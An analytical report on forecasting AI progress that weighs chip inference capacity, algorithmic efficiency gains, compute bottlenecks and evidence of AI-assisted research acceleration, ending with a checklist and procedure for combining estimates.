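Chips that can do the same number of arithmetic operations per second may still run a model at different speeds. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and it reads that memory 1.4 times as fast. Measured by arithmetic operations, each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, but Wing reports that the H200 runs Llama 70B, a model from Meta, up to 1.9 times as fast. The faster memory explains much of the speedup, and the extra memory lets the chip serve more users in each batch.

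*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to account for such differences. The index estimates how many AI agents a chip can serve at once, based on the chip's arithmetic speed, memory, links to other chips and supported number formats. In the standard task, each request has 262,000 tokens already stored from earlier steps and about 1,000 new ones. The chip does little arithmetic on the stored tokens but has to keep their data in memory and read it repeatedly.

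Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for AI agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold, while peak 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures cover the year to the second quarter of 2026, and the 90% range for the larger one is 4.2 to 5.1, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. By mid-2026 they provided about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but only half of its peak arithmetic. In Li's model, the GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of the H200. The GB300 reads memory about 1.7 times as fast, and using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones could double that gain. The remaining factor of about 2.4 would have to come from larger memory, faster links and other improvements.

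The 4.6-fold growth in the total stock of inference capacity should slow towards 3.3-fold, because chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. The next chip generation should also bring a smaller gain. Epoch AI expects Rubin to provide about 2.2 times the GB300's inference capacity per chip. If Nvidia switched entirely from the GB300 to Rubin within a year and its unit sales grew by 31%, as they did in 2026, the inference capacity it sold would grow about 2.9-fold.

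The index also assumes good software, which may be why the GB300 fell so far short of its predicted throughput with Kimi K3. If so, better software might double the capacity of some installed chips. Part of the problem is outside the chip because, as SemiAnalysis explains, an operator has to send each conversation to a machine that already holds its earlier tokens, or move the stored data quickly between machines.

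Benchmarks of real systems can show much larger gains than Li's. Nvidia reports that its GB300 system serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Li's eightfold gain per chip would be only about fourfold per megawatt, because a GB300 chip can draw about twice as much power as an H200.

The tests measure different things. Nvidia's figure comes from a benchmark by the research firm Artificial Analysis, which counts only agents that receive answers fast enough. If an older system can barely meet the speed target, it can serve very few agents, and the ratio of the new system to the old one becomes very large. The benchmark's requests are also shorter, averaging about 27,000 tokens. The 20-fold gain may be right for a customer who needs that speed and uses that model, but it is too high for estimating the inference capacity of the world's chips.

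### A checklist for reported gains

1. Did the researchers measure operations or time? If a method reaches the same result with fewer operations of the same kinds, assume that the gain carries over. If they measured only time, find out how much of the gain came from higher utilisation.
2. How close is the new code to the chip's peak? Code that runs at 70% of peak can become at most 1.4 times as fast. Expect lower utilisation at first when the next chip arrives.
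3. How many installed chips have the necessary feature? If a feature doubles the speed of Blackwell chips and they hold half of the world's peak compute, total capacity rises by at most half.
4. How much of the whole job becomes faster? A twofold gain on 30% of the work makes the job only 1.18 times as fast.
5. Does the forecast already include the gain? H100-equivalents include FP8, and the Inference Performance Index includes faster memory and links. Adding these gains separately would count them twice.
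6. Did both chips run the same model, with equally mature software and the same speed target? Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model trained on one chip may perform poorly on another without changes.
7. Has anyone repeated the result on a different chip? If not, use the full gain only for the chip in the test, and allow a year or more for engineers to adapt the method to others.

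## Working out which constraint binds, and for how long

A constraint binds if easing it would bring the forecast result sooner. To compare equipment delays with better algorithms, a forecaster can convert both into growth in effective compute over the same period. This is difficult because efficiency gains may slow when compute growth does.

### Efficiency gains during a wait

Suppose a developer orders a power transformer in December 2026, waits 128 weeks for it, and can't add any chips until it arrives in May 2029. Meanwhile, better training methods make its existing chips more useful. The table shows the effect at four annual rates of improvement: 1.6x, as experiments at a fixed scale suggest; 3x, an older estimate; 4x, a central estimate for the frontier; and 10x, Anson Ho's best guess. The last two columns assume that physical compute normally grows 2.5x a year.

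| Yearly efficiency gain | Rise in the value of existing chips over 128 weeks | Time for efficiency to grow 2.5-fold | Lasting delay from a one-year freeze in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 3× | 23 months | 8 months |
| 3× | 15× | 10 months | 5.5 months |
| 4× | 30× | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10× | 285× | 5 months | 3 months |

A one-year freeze in capacity leaves a developer about five and a half months behind where it would have been, even after growth resumes. With efficiency growing threefold a year, effective compute triples during the freeze instead of growing 7.5-fold. Ten months of efficiency gains make up for the lost capacity growth, but the developer would have had those gains anyway. Competitors who kept adding chips for the full 128 weeks would have the same efficiency gains and 9.5 times the compute they started with.

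Chip supply is likely to slow compute growth, but much less than a freeze would. If chip output doubles in 2028 instead of growing 2.4-fold, it will be a sixth lower. Algorithmic efficiency gains of 4 times a year would make up for that in under two months. So if those gains don't depend on compute, physical limits will have little effect on frontier training through 2028.

### If compute stops growing

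Scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of the log gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. If those improvements ended when compute stopped growing, only the remaining 12% would continue, and the overall rate would fall from 2.1 times a year to 2.1^0.12, or about 1.1. Existing chips would then become about 24% more useful over a 128-week wait, compared with six times as useful at the full rate.

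This calculation is too pessimistic because a developer with a fixed budget can still benefit from a new scale-dependent method. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 77-fold gain at 2017 levels of compute and a 352-fold gain at 2023 levels. In log terms, about three-quarters of the 2023 gain was already available at 2017 levels of compute. The rate of 1.1 therefore applies only if researchers discover no similar method during the freeze.

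The calculation also leaves out post-training, most improvements in data and everything invented after 2023. Patel and Han's experiments and the NanoGPT speedrun both suggest gains of about 1.6 times a year with the size of the training run held fixed. However, researchers developed many of those methods while their employers were buying more compute every year, so these results don't show how quickly researchers would find new methods if compute stopped growing.

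Compute limits could slow the discovery of better algorithms because a method that works best at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even reduce performance at small scales and improve it at large ones. A developer without spare compute for larger tests would probably reject them.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

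Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than finished models. It also reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Researchers could partly make up for a shortage of compute by designing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

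The result is an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more research labor can largely replace missing compute. If it is below 1, extra labor soon stops helping. The table shows how much total research effort rises when labor increases and compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

| σ | Ten times the labor | A hundred times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |
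| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they counted total research compute, σ was 2.58. When they counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. As models grow, each of these experiments needs more compute, so cheaper chips don't necessarily allow more of them.

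The data aren't good enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments is constant. They warn that if the true ratio changed over time, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. Still, controlling for model size completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if total compute were the right measure. This is weak evidence that the size of experiments matters.

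### Forecasts under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the case in which compute is the only input to research. They forecast an AI system's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system can complete half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Their model has two equations:

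Y = F(A × C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is training efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. The constant β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. After an adjustment period, log A grows λ/β times as fast as log E. If C and E both grow half as fast in log terms (for example, doubling each year instead of quadrupling), the time horizon also grows half as fast.

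OpenAI's own spending projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. In the model, AI systems would then reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. Reaching 80% reliability on these tasks would take seven years longer than the trend suggests. Delays are longer for higher targets because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If extra compute also has diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

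Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. With OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, stopping compute growth would cut growth in the time horizon by about 90%.

Models' time horizons have recently grown faster than they would if they were strictly proportional to compute. In the historical data, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Redwood Research more recently found that task lengths double about every three months, which would require compute to grow about 16-fold a year if the two were still proportional. OpenAI's total compute grew only about fourfold in 2025. Something else must have sped up progress, although a shortage of compute might still slow it.

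A forecaster can represent the disagreement with one number, the share s of log efficiency gains that depends on growth in compute. If efficiency grows 4 times a year while compute grows 2.5 times, then at a different rate of compute growth, g, yearly efficiency growth becomes:

4^(1 − s + s × ln g / ln 2.5)

The table multiplies this by g to get the yearly growth in effective compute.

| Share that depends on compute growth | Compute grows 2.5× | Compute grows 1.5× | Compute frozen |
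|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10× | 6.0× | 4.0× |
| 50% | 10× | 4.1× | 2.0× |
| 88% | 10× | 3.0× | 1.2× |
| 100% | 10× | 2.8× | 1.0× |

A reasonable guess is that about half of the gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on growth in compute, with a range of 25% to 90%. Gains of 1.6 times a year at a fixed scale make up about a third, in log terms, of an overall gain of 4 times a year. Up to two-thirds could therefore depend on larger training runs, though some post-training gains probably don't. The share that depends on compute would be higher if a lack of compute for experiments also slows progress.

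### When AI does part of the research

AI systems that help with research could make progress less dependent on compute by supplying more labor. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate when this would accelerate progress even if compute and human staff stopped growing.

The condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research inputs, in log terms. Both are estimated to grow threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. The second is how strongly capability responds to efficiency, estimated at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much research effort rises with each additional point on that index. To meet the condition, it would have to rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point.

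Their rough estimate of the actual figure is a 9% productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. Anthropic's engineers later reported being about four times as productive with AI, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If efficiency grows by a factor of 4 each year, with the other assumptions unchanged, the threshold falls to 12%. At Ho's factor of 10, it falls to 7%, and AI research would already be speeding itself up. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate. If the gain was really twofold, the return per point was only about 4%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share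 of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

A scale-dependent bottleneck could also stop the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further, to 1,000, adds nothing.

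They also suggest that researchers may have found so many methods that favor large runs because their employers kept making runs larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, as some university labs already do. The historical share of scale-dependent gains could then overstate the effect of a freeze.

AI labor also has limits so far. When METR set AI agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, they found cheap improvements quickly, but progress nearly stopped once an attempt had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a labor cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents may also speed up only part of the work. If the code for one component can become at most twice as fast, automating research on it gives a short burst of progress, after which other components limit the total.

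Some models of rapid self-improvement leave out compute limits. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers when AI labor can replace human labor, but not when a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent an acceleration, so its results can't rule out that such a shortage would matter.

### GPT-5: a smaller run with more research behind it

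GPT-5 is the best-known case of a developer improving its flagship model without a larger training run. OpenAI released it in 2025, when compute was scarce, and used less of it for the final training run than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI still found large gains on benchmarks compared with GPT-4.

OpenAI had reasons other than scarcity. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI then concentrated on post-training, which it didn't yet know how to scale up to the size of its largest pretraining runs.

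OpenAI's total compute for research and development probably grew despite the smaller run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on this compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If each dollar bought 49% more computing power in 2025, that would be about 2.7 times as much compute. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

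Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI learned to scale post-training. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6's training compute, but it attributes part of its sharp fall in pretraining loss in 2026 to long-term investments in compute. GPT-5 therefore shows that efficiency can replace a larger training run for one model generation, but it is poor evidence that a developer could keep improving its models with a fixed total supply of compute.

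### Anthropic's faster progress in 2026

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was about twice as fast, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

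METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI's help with research, though with wide uncertainty. METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that assessment, because its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

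This is the best evidence that efficiency progress can speed up without a matching rise in compute growth. It doesn't show that Anthropic could have made the same progress with fixed compute, because the company's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and AI assistants run on some of that compute.

The size of the acceleration also gives reason for caution. Suppose effective compute had been growing 10-fold a year, with compute growing 2.5-fold and efficiency 4-fold. Each 10-fold increase adds about the same number of points to the index, so doubling the pace requires effective compute to grow 100-fold a year. If compute still grows 2.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow 40-fold. Even a 1.3-fold acceleration, METR's low figure, would require efficiency to grow about 8-fold a year.

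Part of that may be a measurement problem. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect AI research to speed up narrow, easily tested abilities before broader ones. The surveys are even weaker evidence. Staff said in informal polls that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight.

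Outsiders can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative in the roughly 100-page report it submitted, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap," according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's own researchers also disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

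Progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated, so forecasters should test an efficiency gain of at least eightfold a year for 2027. The finding about bottlenecks deserves less weight because METR itself had little confidence in it.

### The main positions

Gundlach and colleagues argue that infrastructure sets the pace of progress, because limits on energy, chips or permission to build could substantially slow algorithmic progress as well. The most valuable methods, they argue, need large runs to deliver their gains and to be recognized as valuable. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model points more strongly to the same conclusion, though they accept that its central assumption is contestable. Developers' behavior also supports this view, since companies that expected the next gains to come from algorithms alone would have little reason to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to data centers.

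The Anthropic assessment is the main counterevidence, because progress there accelerated without faster growth in training compute. The spending argument is also weaker than it seems, since developers need many of those chips to serve customers. And if Cunningham and colleagues are right that researchers adapt to the compute they have, estimates based on past trends overstate how much a slowdown in compute growth would slow progress.

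At the other end of the debate, thezvi sees no clear bottleneck and writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. On this view, AI researchers would keep finding efficiency gains on existing chips, so a delayed substation would hardly matter. Ho adds that gains from better data may avoid the compute bottleneck. For instance, developers could use AI to build better reinforcement learning environments.

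But thezvi's extrapolation relies on about a year of faster progress at one company, and on a public report that omits its most useful evidence. AI agents also need compute both to run and to test their ideas. If near-frontier experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's less favorable estimate suggests, a hundred times as many AI researchers would achieve little without more chips.

Ho and Cunningham et al. take intermediate positions, in which compute and efficiency support each other. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks but doesn't think they rule out a rapid acceleration. Ho gives odds of roughly 15% to the extreme case of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year after AI takes over research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a milder forecast, in which limits on compute would slow growth in time horizons "somewhat" and more investment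 in algorithms would partly offset this.

Efficiency gains can also speed up construction by raising revenue, at least until factories and grid connections reach their limits. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026.

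The middle position is open to the objection that it can fit almost any outcome. A forecaster can avoid this by committing to a value for the share of efficiency growth that depends on compute growth. If that share is 50%, slowing compute growth from 2.5x to 1.5x a year should cut efficiency growth from 4x to about 2.7x a year. If efficiency kept growing 4x a year well after such a slowdown, the share would have to be lower.

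The middle position fits the evidence best. The cases of GPT-5 and Anthropic show that progress can continue or speed up without larger training runs, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped adding compute. The three economic studies, all of which Parker Whitfill coauthored, also give reasons to expect that progress depends on compute to some extent, though they can't establish how much.

### How long each limit is likely to last

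Efficiency is the more important limit on the best models that developers can train through 2027. Compute should keep growing quickly, and METR saw no major bottleneck in that period. In 2028, if compute growth falls to 2.0x a year and half of efficiency gains depend on compute growth, effective compute would grow about 6.8x instead of 10x. Developers would end the year about two months behind the earlier trend, and each further year at that rate would add another two months.

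Physical compute is already the limit on how many people and agents can use AI. It will probably remain so through 2028 if demand keeps growing faster than chip supply and inference efficiency combined. Cheaper inference may also increase use, so it can't be relied on to free chips for training.

The grid connection or the wait for power transformers can be the binding limit for a single developer without reserved equipment, even if world capacity is growing. Renting capacity elsewhere would end the constraint sooner than waiting for the site to be ready.

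### A procedure for combining the estimates

1. Choose what to forecast. For frontier training, combine training compute with an efficiency gain of about 4 times a year. For the amount of a fixed kind of work that AI can do, combine inference capacity with a gain of about 3. For a follower trying to match an existing model, use a catch-up rate of 10 to 20.
2. Estimate yearly growth in physical compute from chips and sites that can be ready in time. Apply delays to dates, and change the growth rate only if output can't keep up.
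3. Calculate the result with 25%, 50% and 90% of efficiency gains depending on compute growth. This matters only if compute grows faster or slower than it did when researchers measured the gains.
4. Vary the most important inputs first. The table starts from compute growing 2.5 times a year and efficiency 4 times, which gives 100-fold growth in effective compute over two years.

| Input to vary | Range | Effective compute after two years |
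|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain | 2–10× a year | 25–625× |
| Physical growth, with a dependent share of 50% | 2–3× a year | 46–190× |
| Dependent share, if physical growth slows to 1.5× a year | 90% down to 25% | 9–24× |
| Delay to new capacity, with efficiency unchanged | 8 months down to 4 | 54–74× |

5. Spend the most effort on the efficiency rate, which causes by far the widest range. Then test a slowdown in physical growth together with the dependent share. A few months' delay at one large campus should come last, unless the forecast is about that campus or its owner.
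6. Revise the dependent share when compute growth changes. Wait at least a year before doing so, because models released soon after a slowdown will still reflect experiments that developers ran before it. Look at total research compute as well as the size of final training runs, since GPT-5's smaller run hid a large increase in research spending.
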